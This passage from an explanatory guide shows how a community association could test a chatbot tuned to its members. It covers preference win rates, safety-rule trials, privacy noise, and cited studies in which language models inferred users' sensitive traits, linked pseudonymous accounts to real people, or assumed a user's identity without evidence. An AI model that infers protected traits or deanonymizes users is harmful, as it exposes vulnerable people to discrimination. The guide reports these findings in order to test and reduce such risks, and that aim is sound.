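((1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / 0.10)² ≈ 194

If the within-person correlation is again 0.2, each member of a panel of 60 would have to make two comparisons to reach the equivalent of 96 independent ones, and eight to reach 194.

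The testers should be members who did not supply the training data. They should judge many questions, because a result from eight questions mostly reflects those eight. If each of the 60 workshop participants wrote four questions, the association would have 240, and two testers could judge each one.

A chatbot with a good win rate can still have a rare but dangerous fault, so the association should test safety rules separately. If the chatbot sends the vomiting traveller to hospital in all of 60 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be almost 5%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% would take 299 trials without a failure. A doctor can check these answers so that members don't have to.

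### Letting members run the test

The association can run the whole test and give the developer only the total:

1. It keeps the test questions secret until the developer has finished training.
2. A volunteer puts each question to both models and removes anything that would show which model wrote which answer.
3. Each tester sees the two answers in random order and picks one. A tie counts as half a win for each model.
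4. The association adds up the choices, publishes the win rate and the number of testers, and deletes the individual records once someone has checked the sum.

If the models run on the developer's computers, the questions will remain in the developer's logs, and the association should write new questions for the next version. The developer also has to trust the association's arithmetic, so the two could appoint an independent statistician who may inspect the records but not copy them.

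An exact total reveals a tester's choices only to someone who knows everyone else's. If that still worries members, the association can add noise to the total with an epsilon of 1. With 60 testers, the noise has a standard deviation of 2.4 percentage points and lowers the chance of detecting a true win rate of 60% from 81% to about two-thirds. Having 80 testers make eight comparisons each would bring that chance back to 81%. Because nobody took part in both the training and the test, each member's comparisons enter only one private release.

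Members should judge the answers themselves, since outsiders may look for different things. Weidinger and colleagues found from their raters' explanations that outsiders seemed more likely to cite a refusal or disclaimer as a reason for clearing a conversation. Some disagreements arose because raters understood the instructions differently, for example on whether a fictional story could break the rules, so the association should first test its instructions on a few people.

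### Can a model guess who belongs to the group?

A model that has learned what members prefer might use this knowledge in reverse to guess who is a member. Suppose 80% of members and 10% of other people prefer answers that do not refer them to a family doctor. If 0.5% of users belong to the group, someone with this preference has only a 3.9% chance of being a member. But if the model learns of three such preferences, and they are independent among both members and others, the odds rise by a factor of 8 each time:

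(0.005 / 0.995) × 8³ ≈ 2.6

That is a 72% chance of membership, although the user has never mentioned the illness. Real preferences overlap, so the true figure would probably be lower.

Several recent studies show that ordinary text can reveal sensitive traits. *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026) reports that even simple classifiers could often identify traits such as gender or country of origin from Reddit comments better than a naive guess. Nobody seems to have tested whether tuning a model for a small protected group makes such guesses more accurate.

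In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) generated 240 conversations from profiles in an American health survey. They told the simulated users to treat personal information as private, but another model still inferred at least one sensitive mental health attribute in 239 of the conversations. Its first guesses across all attributes were right 76.5% of the time. However, the conversations were artificial, and their subject made mental health easy to infer.

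Results from real conversations on mixed topics are less alarming. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a strong model, Kimi K2.6, could guess seven traits of PRISM participants from single conversations. Only its guesses about gender and English proficiency did better than always guessing the most common group.

Models also tend to guess the majority group when they have no evidence. *DAIQ* (Panda, Patel and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models on 212 neutral questions, such as what to know before a cruise. Many named the asker's gender, race or social class anyway, and usually chose the dominant one. GPT-5 almost always declined. A single general question is therefore more likely to make a model overlook a member of a small group than expose one, but a long history of questions about an illness could expose them.

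Such histories can also identify a person. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) shows that language models can link pseudonymous accounts to real people at scale, and warns that the risk grows with each detail a person posts. Careful editing may not be enough because, according to *Beyond PII* (2025), removing names does little against indirect clues, such as a landmark that gives away a city. This is a good reason to use invented travellers and patients in the prompts instead of members' own stories.

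### Reducing the risk of exposure

A developer can apply the adapter whenever a question concerns the illness, whoever asks. Relatives, nurses and students also ask these questions, so using the adapter does not mark someone as a member of the group. If users have to switch it on, the setting should be labeled by what it does, for example "plain answers, fewer referrals", and not by the group's name. The developer can also instruct the model not to guess sensitive traits, which greatly reduced guessing in the tests by Panda and colleagues.

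To check for leaks, the association could write conversations for invented members and non-members that don't mention the illness. It would then ask the model, with and without the adapter, to guess who is a member. If the adapter makes the guesses more accurate, the developer should remove the features responsible.

Rules on who may receive such guesses also matter. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a model could infer from their chats. The users were more often curious than distressed, but they were much less comfortable with advertisers and outside apps using the inferences than with the chatbot's provider doing so. Eighteen volunteers cannot represent people who could lose a job or a residence permit if exposed, and such people may not want the provider to make these inferences either.

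### Members who want something different

Members can disagree, as in the example of frankness about life expectancy, and the win rate may not show this. A rate of 60% could mean that every member prefers the new model six times out of ten, or that 60% of members always prefer it and 40% never do. The association can tell these cases apart by checking each tester's eight choices before it deletes the records. If a sizeable minority nearly always prefers the old model, the developer should offer a choice.

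Group membership may also be a poor predictor of what a person wants on other subjects. When Chen and colleagues added demographics and experience with chatbots to their prediction model, its accuracy fell by 0.55 percentage points.

Models can apply a stereotype to a user even when the user contradicts it. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, simulated users who stated their identity and then discussed topics stereotypically linked to another group. For some groups, the models' internal picture of the user matched the topics instead of the stated identity. The three models were small, but developers of larger ones can run the same kind of test. For example, they could simulate a patient who asks for long, technical answers. The chatbot would pass only if it kept giving such answers instead of returning to the plain style that most members of the patient's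 group prefer.

Assumptions about identity can also affect advice, though it is unclear how much. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) found in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* that signs of a user's ethnicity, gender or age changed models' medical, political and salary advice. The 2026 study of PRISM and Community Alignment conversations found only small differences between groups. Where recommended salaries differed significantly, the two groups furthest apart differed by an average of $342, while recommendations after two individual conversations could differ by as much as $20,000. The topic of the earlier conversation predicted the advice better than the user's identity did. A member who has just discussed the illness might therefore get different job advice even if the model never infers that they belong to the group. The association can test for this by asking the same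 unrelated question after a conversation about the illness and after one about another topic, such as gardening.
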